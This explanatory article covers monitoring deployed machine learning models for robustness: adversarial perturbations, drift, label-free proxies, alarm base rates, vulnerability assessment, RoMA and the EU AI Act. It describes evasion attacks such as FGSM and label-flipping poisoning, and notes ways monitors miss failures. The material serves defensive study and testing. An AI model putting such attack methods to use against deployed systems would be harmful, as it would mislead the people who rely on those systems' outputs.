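# Monitoring the robustness of deployed machine learning models against adversarial and unexpected inputs

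## What robustness is and what a monitor can see

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples, rather than a set of rules that a programmer writes by hand. Developers of an image classifier train it on thousands of labelled photographs, test it on new ones, and then deploy it, or put it to use on inputs from real users, cameras or sensors. Good test results support confidence in the deployed model only while the new inputs resemble the test inputs. Often they don't, as when snow covers a road sign, a hospital's patients have a new disease, or somebody alters an image to fool the classifier. Engineers therefore use a monitor, a procedure that observes the deployed model (the primary model) and raises an alarm when a chosen quantity crosses a threshold.

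Without a monitor, such failures tend to pass unnoticed, because a classifier returns a wrong answer in the same form as a right one. Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, asked 30 practitioners to pick their five main problems with models in production. Silent failure had 19 mentions, data unlike the training data had 17, and deliberate attacks had 9. When asked how they find out that a model is malfunctioning, 19 named complaints and other user feedback, and 16 named monitoring tools. These counts come from a small convenience sample, so they give some idea of what practitioners worry about but are a poor measure of how often each failure happens.

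### Robustness and the inputs that threaten it

*Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) defines a model as robust if specified changes to its inputs do not push its performance below a specified tolerance. Without these two specifications, "robust" is too vague to check. The tolerance depends on the use, and a model that supports clinical decisions has far less room for error than a spam filter. The claim "the sign classifier is robust" becomes checkable when restated as "the sign classifier's accuracy stays above 90 percent in moderate snow." That claim can be true even if the classifier fails in fog.

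Ben Braiek and Khomh treat good performance on ordinary inputs as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. One simple measure of robustness they describe is a model's accuracy (the share of its predictions that are right) on changed inputs divided by its accuracy on the original ones. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 95 percent on clear images to 76 percent on snowy ones scores 0.80. A classifier that falls from 60 to 57 percent scores 0.95, even though it is less accurate on both kinds of image.

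An adversarial input is one that somebody deliberately altered or constructed to make a model fail. Their example is a medical image with added noise, too faint for a person to notice, that leads a classifier to label a harmless mole as a malignant tumour. Researchers usually limit how far the attacker may go. If x is the original input and x′ the altered one, the attacker must keep the distance between them within a perturbation budget, written ε:

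‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

For example, *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) sets ε at 8/255 and measures distance by the largest single change, so no colour value of any pixel can change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Such a budget makes claims precise but narrow. A guarantee within ε does not cover a person who puts on sunglasses to defeat a face detector, because the sunglasses change a few pixels by a large amount.

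Corrupted inputs contain unintended damage, such as snow covering a traffic sign that the training photographs show only in clear weather. Out-of-distribution inputs are a broader category that includes any input unlike the training data, whether or not anyone intended it. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) gives the well-known example of a classifier that has learned to predict "cow" from grass. It can do well on photographs of pastures and fail on a cow on a beach.

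These categories overlap, because both heavy snow and an attack can make an image out-of-distribution. But a person and many statistical tests may fail to distinguish the altered mole image from the training images, so a monitor that detects unusual inputs will not necessarily detect attacks.

### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

Drift is a change over time in the distribution of inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes its variants as changes in probabilities. Feature drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs; prediction drift is a change in P(Ŷ), the distribution of the model's predictions; and concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each correct output given the input. Concept drift is usually harmful because the rule the model learned no longer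 holds, but feature drift and prediction drift may be harmless. For example, if a shop advertises to older customers, the share of page visits by younger ones drops. This may set off a drift alarm even though the shop's model for predicting which customers will leave works as well as before.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, from before and after the arrival of COVID-19. A classifier looked for 14 conditions in each image. The first wave of the pandemic changed the inputs, and a statistical test on the images and the classifier's outputs detected the change after a delay. Yet the classifier's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random image with a condition higher than a random image without it, hardly moved. This AUROC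 was an average over all conditions, which can hide a decline on one of them. When Kore and colleagues simulated drift by changing the mix of hospital sites, performance scores for single conditions moved more than the averages did.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case with no such loophole. It uses two X-ray classifiers that are neural networks, which pass an input through layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. The last step in each classifier multiplies 1,024 activations by a fixed table of weights to get 18 outputs. Because there are far more activations than outputs, the activations can shift together in certain directions so that their effects on the outputs cancel. The researchers applied such shifts at three strengths to both classifiers, and the outputs stayed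 the same to within about 4 parts in 100 trillion. A monitor on the activations raised an alarm in all six cases, while a monitor on the outputs raised none. These shifts would not occur naturally in a hospital, and both classifiers had missed the quality bar that the researchers set in advance. Neither point matters much here, because the experiment only had to show that a statistically sound alarm can accompany a change that has no effect on the predictions.

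Conversely, robustness can fall while the inputs stay the same when developers update the model. Angioni and colleagues compared seven published image classifiers, all built to withstand attacks, on the same 2,000 small photographs. Even when the new model was more robust on average than the one it replaced, attacks that had failed against the old model succeeded against the new one on roughly 2 to 6 percent of the photographs.

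Further training can damage robustness much more. In one update, Angioni and colleagues took a successor that was more robust than the old model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) with a method that preserves the old model's correct answers on ordinary images but ignores attacks. Compared with the old model, the error on ordinary images fell from 15.48 to 5.35 percent, while the error under attack rose from 44.05 to 84.05 percent. Tracking accuracy alone would have shown only the improvement. This result was extreme, and for another pair of models the same method left the error under attack almost unchanged, at 41.10 percent compared with 41.55 before. When Angioni and colleagues included attacks in the fine-tuning for the first pair and penalised any loss of the old model's robustness, the error under attack was 40.45 percent, with a smaller gain on ordinary images.

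Other experiments had similar results. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) covers seven fine-tuning methods and five datasets. It reports that early training steps typically improve both accuracy and robustness, but then accuracy keeps rising while robustness declines, as the model comes to rely on features that predict well but are easy to disturb. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that fine-tuning after pruning (removing parts of a network to make it smaller) reduces robustness much faster than accuracy, even when the fine-tuning includes adversarial inputs.

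A monitor that tracks only inputs would therefore miss a harmful update, and it would have raised an alarm over the X-rays even though average performance held steady. Drift is a reason to check robustness but does not measure it.

### Working without correct labels

Comparing each prediction with the correct answer, called the label, measures performance directly, but in use the label is usually missing when it would help. Kore and colleagues note that a diagnosis may follow the X-ray by days, weeks or months, and that paying experts to label images continuously costs too much for many hospitals. Software can extract labels from doctors' notes, but drift can corrupt those labels too. Earlier research found that the tone of the notes differs for obese patients, for example, so a change in the mix of patients may change the quality of the labels as well as the inputs.

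Monitors therefore rely on proxies, which are quantities that can be computed without labels and tend to correlate with errors. The simplest proxy uses the scores that a classifier assigns to the possible classes. Abdelkader and colleagues describe the usual version, in which the monitor treats the highest score as the model's confidence and flags the input if that score is below a threshold. Other proxies include the distance between an input and the training data, and disagreement between two models.

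Every proxy relies on an assumption. Using confidence as a proxy assumes that the model gives lower scores to inputs it is likely to get wrong. This is plausible for a blurred photograph but much less so for an attack, because the attacker typically searches within the budget for the alteration that maximizes the model's error, and such a search tends to end in confident mistakes. Badea and colleagues note the more general problem that a shift can change either the proxy or the errors without changing the other.

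Despite this, methods that need no labels are common. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies, 100 from the academic literature and 36 from "grey" literature such as preprints, company websites and tool documentation. Of the academic studies, 52 percent needed no labels during use. In the grey literature, 36 percent needed none and another 42 percent needed labels for some of the inputs.

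### Alarms, estimates and scheduled measurements

A monitor can produce an alarm on one input, an estimate for a stream of inputs, or a measurement that engineers repeat on a schedule. These outputs support different decisions, and people often overstate what monitoring achieves because they confuse one with another.

An alarm on one input can arrive before anyone acts on the prediction, so the system can withhold the answer, pass the case to a person, or fall back on a simpler and safer rule. Out-of-distribution detection usually works this way. Drift detection, as Leest and colleagues explain, works on batches instead. It might show that this week's images differ from last year's, or that accuracy has probably fallen by three points, and the natural response is to collect labels, investigate, or retrain. It does not identify which inputs went wrong, and it takes time because the batch has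 to be collected first. Most of the simulated-drift tests by Kore and colleagues compared sets of 4,000 X-rays, which a large provider may collect in days and a small one in months.

A scheduled measurement runs a fixed test on the model, such as the same attack on the same thousand images every week and after every update. The first run after the update that almost doubled the error under attack would have detected the increase. Because the test does not use the inputs the model receives in deployment, it would not reveal an ongoing attack or show that the hospital has bought a new scanner.

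### Thresholds and rare events

Most monitors compute a score for each input, or for each batch, and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Two numbers describe how well this works. The detection rate is the share of bad cases that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of good cases that do. Moving the threshold trades one against the other. A stricter threshold prevents some false alarms and misses some bad cases, so a detection rate means little until one knows the false alarm rate at the same threshold. (Researchers also use measures that summarise performance over all thresholds.)

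A monitor's detection rate also depends on which cases the evaluation counts as bad, and two published rates can differ for this reason alone. Suppose an attacker alters an image, the classifier still labels it correctly, and the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm is a correct detection if every altered input counts as bad, but a false alarm if only wrong predictions do.

The harder difficulty is rarity. Imagine a service that receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are adversarial, and a monitor with a detection rate of 95 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent. On an average day the monitor catches 95 of the 100 attacks. It also raises an alarm on 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless inputs, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,094 alarms in total, fewer than one in a hundred is real. In general, if a share p of the inputs is bad, d is the detection rate and f the false alarm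 rate, then

share of alarms that are real = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

Raising the detection rate barely helps. At 100 percent, the monitor would catch five more attacks but still raise the same 9,999 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real with detection still at 95 percent, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095 percent, or one in 10,500 harmless inputs. If attackers sent 10,000 inputs a day instead of 100, nearly half of the original monitor's alarms would be real.

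Counting the alarms does not help detect the small attack either. With no attacks, the monitor would raise 10,000 alarms on an average day, and if the inputs are independent of one another, that count would typically vary by about 100 by chance. The 100 attacks add only 94 alarms, which is within that variation. Labeling a random sample of a thousand inputs a day would not help much, since it would include an adversarial input only about once every ten days.

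Whether a 1 percent false alarm rate is acceptable therefore depends on what an alarm triggers. Ten thousand false alarms a day may be fine if each triggers a second automatic check that costs a fraction of a cent, but that number is unworkable if a radiologist has to review each case. Staff who see a hundred false alarms for each real one will also learn to ignore the alarms.

### The approaches and the evidence behind them

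Naveed and colleagues list four traditional approaches to monitoring robustness, along with learned monitors. A vulnerability assessment measures how easily the primary model can be made to fail, for example by attacking it. An auxiliary model performs the same task as the primary model, and a monitor treats disagreement between their predictions as a warning. A formal specification is a requirement written precisely enough for a program to check. Distribution metrics are designed to measure how much the data in use differ from the training data. A learned monitor uses a decision rule trained on data, which Naveed and colleagues consider especially useful for neural networks, where explicit rules and thresholds are hard to write down.

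The review found little research on any of them. Its table of robustness techniques lists 12 of the 136 studies. Five cover the traditional approaches, with two on distribution metrics and one on each of the others, and seven cover learned monitors. By the review's own classification, three of the 12 are conceptual papers, eight report laboratory or similar academic tests, and only one includes an evaluation in a real-world setting. Robustness made up 6 percent of what the academic studies monitored and 2 percent in the grey literature. Data drift made up 18 percent in the academic studies and 26 percent in the grey literature.

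The counts understate how much relevant research exists. Naveed and colleagues excluded the many papers they found that only present a technique for detecting drift or out-of-distribution inputs, as well as work on monitoring large language models and other foundation models. A search for "monitoring" also misses most work on adversarial attacks and the formal verification of neural networks. Much of the evidence on whether these approaches work comes from those neighbouring fields, where researchers often tested a model before release, without a stream of live inputs.

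## Vulnerability assessment: measuring how easily a deployed model can be made to fail

In a vulnerability assessment, engineers attack their own model and measure how often the attacks succeed. The first run, usually before release, gives a baseline. They repeat it after every update or at fixed intervals, and treat a result much worse than the baseline as an alarm. They attack a copy of the deployed model with labelled test inputs, so they avoid the shortage of labels that hampers most monitors. However, testing a copy, like any scheduled measurement, cannot detect an attack in progress.

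Repeating the same run on an unchanged model produces the same result, apart from any randomness in the attack. A rerun is therefore worthwhile only when the model, the software around it, the known attacks, or the inputs users send have changed.

### Attack success rate and accuracy under attack

An attack program takes each test input and searches within the perturbation budget ε for an altered version that the model gets wrong. One of the simplest searches is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It works out, for each number in the input, whether raising or lowering that number increases the model's error, and then moves every number by ε in the harmful direction:

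x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here L is the model's error on the input x, and ∇L lists how steeply L rises with each number in x. FGSM takes a single step, while stronger attacks take many small ones and recompute the slopes after each one. Computing the slopes requires access to the model's internals, which its owner has but an outsider may not.

Two formulas summarise the outcome. Accuracy under attack, A(ε), is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly even after the attack program has done its best within ε. With no attack it equals ordinary accuracy, A(0). The attack success rate, S(ε), is the share of the originally correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones:

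S(ε) = (A(0) − A(ε)) / A(0)

Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 350 of those. Accuracy under attack is 60 percent, and the attack success rate is 350/950, or about 37 percent. Some researchers divide by all 1,000 images instead, which gives 35 percent, so comparing published rates requires checking which denominator each one uses.

Both numbers apply to only one attack budget. Running the attack at several budgets gives a curve that starts at ordinary accuracy and falls as the budget ε grows. The invented figures below describe two releases of the same image classifier.

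| Budget ε | Release 1, accuracy under attack | Release 2, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 95% | 95% |
| 2/255 | 88% | 91% |
| 4/255 | 79% | 76% |
| 8/255 | 60% | 38% |
| 16/255 | 25% | 4% |

The update raises the attack success rate at 8/255 from 37 to 60 percent, but a team that tested only at 2/255 would conclude that it had made the model more robust. Tracking ordinary accuracy would show no difference between these releases. Which row matters most depends on how large a change an attacker could make in practice. When the engineers don't know that, tracking the whole curve is safer than tracking any one point.

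### How large a drop should raise an alarm

Two runs can differ partly by chance, because a test set is a sample of the inputs the model might receive. Suppose accuracy under attack on 1,000 images falls from 60 to 57 percent after an update. If each release had faced its own random set of 1,000 images, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2.2 points, so a 3-point drop would be weak evidence that the model had become less robust.

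Using the same images for both releases makes the comparison much more precise, because only the images whose outcome changed matter. Suppose the attack failed on the old release but succeeded on the new one for 70 images, and the reverse happened for 40. If the update had no overall effect, each of these 110 images would be equally likely to have changed either way, and the gap between the two counts would typically be about 10 (the square root of 110). The actual gap of 30 is unlikely to be due to chance.

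The 70 losses deserve attention even when gains cancel them out, because users who relied on those cases will notice the failures. Angioni and colleagues found such losses in updates that improved robustness on average. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues, 2026) includes both robustness and "non-regressiveness" (an update not breaking what used to work) among the quantities that operators of transport models should monitor continuously.

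### SPATIAL: assessment built into an application

*The SPATIAL Architecture* (Ottun, Marasinghe and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that adds such measurements to existing applications. Developers insert small pieces of code, called AI sensors, into the application. Each sensor sends a request to a separate service that computes one metric, and the result appears on a dashboard for a human operator. The sensors make these requests periodically rather than continuously, for example whenever developers update the model or change a step in building it.

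Two of the metrics concern attacks. Impact measures how much damage an attack does, and complexity measures how much effort it takes, so attacks on a well-protected model have low impact and high complexity. For an evasion attack, which alters the inputs of a finished model, impact is the number of misclassifications the attack achieves, and complexity is the processing needed to generate the altered inputs. For a poisoning attack, which corrupts the training data, impact is the change in accuracy or a similar score, and complexity is the percentage of the training data corrupted.

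The first test application was a phone app that detects when an elderly person falls and calls for help. Ottun and colleagues trained five kinds of model on a public dataset of 11,771 acceleration recordings from 30 people. To simulate poisoning, they flipped the labels of between 1 and 50 percent of the training examples, retrained the models, and tested them on clean data. As the poisoning increased, average accuracy fell from about 90 to 75 percent, but the pattern varied considerably between models. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell only from 97 to 93 percent with 30 percent of the labels flipped, but with 40 percent flipped the model became unusable. A gradual rise in corrupted data might therefore cause little visible loss of accuracy for a long time and then a sudden drop.

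The researchers also looked for a warning sign other than accuracy. They used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the input's features, and measured how much these explanations differed between similar falls. The difference grew with the share of flipped labels. The signal is promising for teams that retrain on newly collected data, but they tested only one neural network and one crude form of poisoning.

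The second application classified network traffic as web browsing, interactive use or video from 21 features such as duration, protocol and speed. Ottun and colleagues used FGSM to attack a neural network and two models built from decision trees with LightGBM and XGBoost. The table adds two columns calculated from their results. Both use the whole-number counts that fit the published percentages on 103 test samples, and the attack success rate assumes that the attack did not turn any wrong answer into a right one.

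| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | 95% confidence interval | Reported impact | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 96% | 71% | 61–79% | 29% | 26% |
| LightGBM | 94% | 72% | 62–80% | 28% | 24% |
| XGBoost | 94% | 54% | 45–64% | 45% | 42% |

All three models clearly lost accuracy. Their ranking is less certain, because with 103 samples each result could easily be off by nine points in either direction. The results for the neural network and LightGBM are too close to distinguish. XGBoost probably did worse, but its gap to the neural network could be anything from about 4 to 30 points. A test of this size could not serve as a reliable alarm for an update that lowers robustness by five points. Reducing the margin of error to three points would require about a thousand samples.

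The uneven mix of traffic adds to the difficulty. Of the 382 recordings in the dataset, 304 were web browsing, so a program that always answers "web" would score about 80 percent on a test set with the same mix. All three models scored below that under attack. A test set with this mix would also contain only about nine recordings of interactive use, too few to measure robustness for that class.

The reported impact appears to be the total error under attack (29 percent for the neural network, whose accuracy under attack was 71 percent), so it includes samples that the models would have misclassified anyway. These add little here because the models were accurate before the attack. But a model with 60 percent ordinary accuracy would get an impact of 40 percent from an attack that did nothing, and an update that made it more accurate would look like an improvement in robustness. The attack success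 rate avoids this problem by counting only samples that the model classified correctly before the attack.

Complexity was 37.86 microseconds for every model because, as Ottun and colleagues explain, they generated the attack on the neural network alone and used the same altered inputs against the other two. Attacks often carry over from one model to another, but they are usually weaker than attacks made for the target, so the tree-based models may be more vulnerable than their scores suggest. Even with a separate attack for each model, the processing time of a one-step method would depend mostly on the size of the model and the speed of the computer. The smallest ε that succeeds, or the number of attempts an attacker needs, would be a better measure of effort. The metric has a different flaw for poisoning. The researchers define complexity as the share of poisoned data, so it necessarily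 rises in step with that share in their results.

SHAP feature importances also changed under the evasion attack on the neural network. For web traffic, the importance of the UDP protocol feature fell by about 16 percent, while that of the TCP protocol feature almost doubled. Ottun and colleagues note that such changes do not show what caused them or how far performance has fallen, so they also computed impact and complexity.

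Ottun and colleagues conclude that this kind of analysis is too slow and needs too much computing power for critical applications. In their load tests, the service that computes impact took about 1.6 seconds on average with nearly 100 simultaneous requests, and explanations for images took even longer as users were added. These delays would matter if every prediction had to wait for a result, but they hardly matter when the analysis runs after each release. The larger burden then is the extra machines and software to maintain, which Ottun and colleagues also report.

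### When to trust a good score

A bad score is convincing evidence that a model is vulnerable, since every successful attack is an example of failure. When a model scores well, we know only that these attacks failed on these inputs against this version of it. Concluding that the deployed model is safe requires three further assumptions.

One assumption is that the attacks in the test are at least as strong as the real ones. A patient attacker may find an alteration that the test missed, so measured accuracy under attack is at best an upper limit on the true value. An update can also raise measured accuracy without making the model more robust. If the new model's error barely changes close to each test input, the slopes that FGSM follows shrink towards zero, and the search fails to find a damaging alteration that still exists within the budget. Engineers can guard against this by running several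 different attacks, including one that does not use slopes, and counting an input as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. They can also test the attack itself with a very large budget. At ε = 128/255 an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, so an attack that leaves accuracy well above the level of guessing is broken. These precautions reduce the uncertainty, but only a mathematical proof of robustness removes it, and such proofs are feasible for far fewer models.

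The test inputs must also resemble those the model receives in use. *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, points out that a robustness result for one sample does not extend to other samples. For example, a model can withstand attacks on last year's road photographs but be fragile on images from a new camera. AESIA recommends testing as extensively as possible within the range of inputs the system is meant for, which also helps developers find parts of that range where the model is unusually weak. After deployment, engineers can also add recent inputs to the tests once their labels arrive. They should report results on old and new inputs separately, because otherwise a batch of harder inputs would look like a drop in the model's robustness.

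The alterations used in a test have to be as realistic as the original inputs. FGSM treats the 21 features of a network recording as ordinary numbers, so unless the engineers restrict it, it can produce a combination that no real connection could have. An actual attacker may pad or delay packets, which changes a few features by a lot. The test can therefore understate a model's robustness by including impossible attacks and overstate it by missing practical ones. Testers can address both problems by altering real traffic and extracting the features again, but this takes more work.

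Finally, the model must not have changed since the test. The fine-tuning by Angioni and colleagues, which almost doubled the error under attack, shows how quickly a score can become out of date. The usual practice is to rerun the assessment after every update and store each score with the exact version of the model. This helps, but a model's behaviour also depends on the software and hardware that run it. AESIA warns that software used to prepare a model for production can reorder calculations or reduce their numerical precision, and recommends keeping the test and production environments identical. Companies that rent a model may not know when to retest it, since the supplier may update it without telling them. Testing on a fixed schedule helps, although a change can still go unnoticed until the next run.

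### Random changes instead of attacks

Most damage to inputs is accidental, caused by things like a scratched lens or a noisy connection. In these cases, it is more useful to know how likely a typical disturbance is to change the model's answer than whether the worst one could. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) estimates this probability without access to the model's internals. It was first used on image classifiers, and *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) adapts it to language models.

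RoMA estimates a quantity called probabilistic local robustness, or plr. For a model N and an input x₀, it is the probability that a random input x within the budget receives the same label as x₀:

plr(x₀) = P( N(x) = N(x₀) ), with x drawn at random from all inputs where ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

RoMA estimates how often random alterations to an input change the model's label. For each alteration, it records the model's confidence in the runner-up class, the strongest alternative to the original label. The closer this score is to the original label's score, the closer the model is to changing its answer. Counting label changes would be simpler, but it gets less information from each alteration. If the label changes once in 10,000 times, a thousand alterations will probably include no change.

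The method then uses the Anderson-Darling test to check whether the recorded scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). If they do not, it applies the Box-Cox transformation, which rescales the scores with a power function to bring them closer to a normal distribution. The fitted curve gives the probability of a score high enough to change the label, even if no such score appeared in the sample.

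For example, suppose a program labels a film review as positive. Over 1,000 altered versions, its score for "negative" averages 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.08. With only two classes, the label changes when that score passes 0.50, which is 3.75 standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a normal curve, the probability of this is about 9 in 100,000, so plr is about 99.99 percent. Counting label changes in the 1,000 versions would most likely have found none, which would show only that the true rate is probably below 0.3 percent.

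The gain in precision depends on the shape of the curve far above the average, where the sample has few scores or none. A test on the available scores can support that shape but cannot confirm it. Levy and colleagues checked RoMA against Exact Count, an algorithm that divides up the whole range of inputs and computes the exact share that fails, and report a difference of no more than 1 percent. On some networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with about 300 neurons each, Exact Count did not finish within 24 hours, whereas RoMA took less than 16 minutes. This is good evidence that RoMA is fast and roughly right on small networks. But an error of 1 percent would be far larger than a failure rate of 9 in 100,000, and nobody can run Exact Count on a large language model to check RoMA's estimate.

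Text also needs a different kind of alteration, because a word can't be changed slightly by adding noise. Levy and colleagues use Word2Vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. They pick positions in a sentence at random and substitute words whose similarity to the original is above 1 − ε, which is 0.65 for their choice of ε = 0.35. They generate up to 1,000 versions of each sentence, pass them to a language model that classifies sentiment, and analyse the runner-up scores as before. In a separate test, they introduce spelling and typing errors.

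They found that robustness varied between models, between kinds of alteration, and between categories within the same task, so a monitor should track each category separately. However, Word2Vec often gives opposites such as "good" and "bad" similar lists of numbers because they occur in similar sentences, so the method may swap one for the other. When such a swap changes the model's label, the new label may be correct. The method covers language models only when they choose among fixed labels, not when they write free text.

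AESIA describes a cruder test of the same kind for a system that detects false reports. The tester selects equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5 percent of the words at random with words from a large Spanish vocabulary, and measures how far the system's answers change. The replacements need not be similar in meaning to the original words, so the altered reports resemble garbled text more than careful rewording.

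These estimates provide little information about resistance to attackers. A model can have a plr of 99.99 percent on an input and still fail every time against an attacker who knows how to find the remaining 0.01 percent, so plr complements accuracy under attack but cannot replace it. Measuring plr again after each update shows whether the model has become more sensitive to accidental changes in its inputs.

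### The upkeep of assessment tools

Most teams use free software libraries instead of writing their own attacks, so an assessment meant to run for years depends on someone maintaining those libraries. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 such tools on GitHub. On January 21, 2026, only five were active, meaning someone had changed the main version of the code in the previous 180 days. Another 22 were inactive, and the owner of the remaining one had archived it.

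A tool's popularity was a poor guide to whether it was still active. CleverHans, the tool with the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), was inactive, as were the widely used Foolbox and AutoAttack. Of the large, long-established libraries, only the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox was still active. Tools typically became inactive about three years after their first code, though the paper gives two different medians, 3.39 and 2.89 years. Evasion attacks made up 89 percent of the tools' attack support, and only three of the 28 tools were designed for large language models.

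Owotogbe and colleagues stress that an inactive tool may still work well. Stability even helps with monitoring, because a score is comparable with the baseline only if the attack is the same. But treating a stable test as up to date is dangerous, because an old library lacks newer attacks and its scores can stay high while the model's real exposure grows. The library may also eventually stop running with current machine learning software.

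Engineers can separate these purposes by keeping a frozen copy of the original attacks for comparisons over time and a second set that they update. When they add an attack to the second set, they need to run it on the previous release as well as the current one. Otherwise, a drop in the score could come from either the new attack or the new model. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the exact version of the tool, the date, the settings and the versions of all supporting software with each result. With that record, somebody can repeat the baseline years later.

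### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which AESIA reproduces, requires systems classified as high-risk to be appropriately robust and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial inputs and poisoned training data. Article 72, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), requires providers to collect and analyse performance data after release so that they can evaluate whether the system still complies.

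The Act does not prescribe an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum score. Article 15 leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the European Commission is to encourage. In the meantime, AESIA's guide indicates what a supervisor may expect. Under the guide, providers should set limits for each robustness metric, give the organisations that use the system a dashboard to track the metrics, and notify those organisations if the system can no longer meet the documented limits.

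The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law signed in July 2026, set new dates for these duties. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the requirements for high-risk systems apply to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.

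## Auxiliary models: treating disagreement as a warning

Unlike vulnerability assessments, monitors that compare the primary model with an auxiliary model for the same task work on the inputs that the deployed system receives. They also need no labels, because when two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong.

Engineers can train a second model independently and run it on every input. They can consult a larger, more trusted model on a random sample of inputs if it is too slow or expensive to run on all of them. Or they can let three or more models vote, which produces a final answer as well as a measure of disagreement. The second model may even be an update running in shadow mode, where it receives live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. (A model trained to predict the primary model's errors performs a different task, so it counts as a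 learned monitor.)

When an auxiliary model disagrees with the primary model on an input, the disagreement can trigger a review of that input. How often the models disagree can also help estimate the primary model's error rate over a whole stream. A sample of inputs is enough for that estimate, but a monitor that checks only 1 percent of inputs misses about 99 percent of the individual failures.

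### What disagreement shows about the error rate

Let a be the primary model's error rate, b the auxiliary model's error rate, and d the share of inputs on which they disagree. Whenever the primary model is wrong, either the auxiliary model gives the same wrong answer or the two disagree. So a cannot exceed b + d. By the same reasoning with the models swapped, b cannot exceed a + d. And because every disagreement involves at least one error, d cannot exceed a + b. Together, these give

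|d − b| ≤ a ≤ b + d

If the auxiliary model is wrong on 5 percent of inputs and the models disagree on 8 percent, the primary model's error rate is between 3 and 13 percent. It is 13 percent if the primary model repeats all of the auxiliary model's mistakes and is also wrong whenever the two disagree. It is 3 percent if the primary model is right on every input the auxiliary model gets wrong, because those inputs account for 5 of the 8 points of disagreement and the primary model is wrong on the other 3.

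The width of this range comes from errors that both models share. If there are only two classes and s is the share of inputs on which both models are wrong, then

a = d − b + 2s

Here s could be anything from 0 to 5 percent, and the disagreements can't narrow that range. If the models failed independently, s would equal a × b, and the formula would give a single answer of about 3.3 percent. A team that assumed independence could therefore report an error rate almost four times too low.

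The same uncertainty affects alarms on single inputs. For two classes, the table shows three possibilities that fit b = 5% and d = 8%.

| Primary model's error rate | Errors both models share | Detection rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| 6% | 1.5% | 75% | 56% |
| 13% | 5% | 62% | 100% |

In all three cases, a service with a million inputs a day would get 80,000 alarms. That may be acceptable for catching ordinary errors if a quick second check follows, but a hundred attacks would be hard to find among them.

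The bounds also depend on b, the auxiliary model's error rate on the current inputs, but engineers usually know only its error rate on an old test set. Suppose disagreement rises from 8 to 20 percent. If b is still 5 percent, the primary model's error rate must now be between 15 and 25 percent, so it has certainly risen. But if the new inputs have also raised b to 15 percent, the range is 5 to 35 percent, and the primary model may be no worse than before.

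The disagreement rate d is easy to estimate. With 1,000 randomly chosen inputs and a true disagreement rate of 8 percent, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points, however large the stream. Experts can then label the 80 or so disagreements. If they find the primary model wrong in 50 of them, its error rate in the sample is at least 5 percent. To estimate the shared errors, they also have to label a random selection of the inputs on which the models agreed.

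### Do models fail on different inputs?

Software engineers faced this question before machine learning was common. Some had proposed that several teams write the same program independently, with a computer taking a vote among the programs' outputs, on the theory that different programmers make different mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of that theory. Students at two American universities used the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random test cases.

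Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the test cases, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. In the worst cases, eight failed at once. The students had worked separately, but some parts of the problem were hard enough to lead different people into related mistakes.

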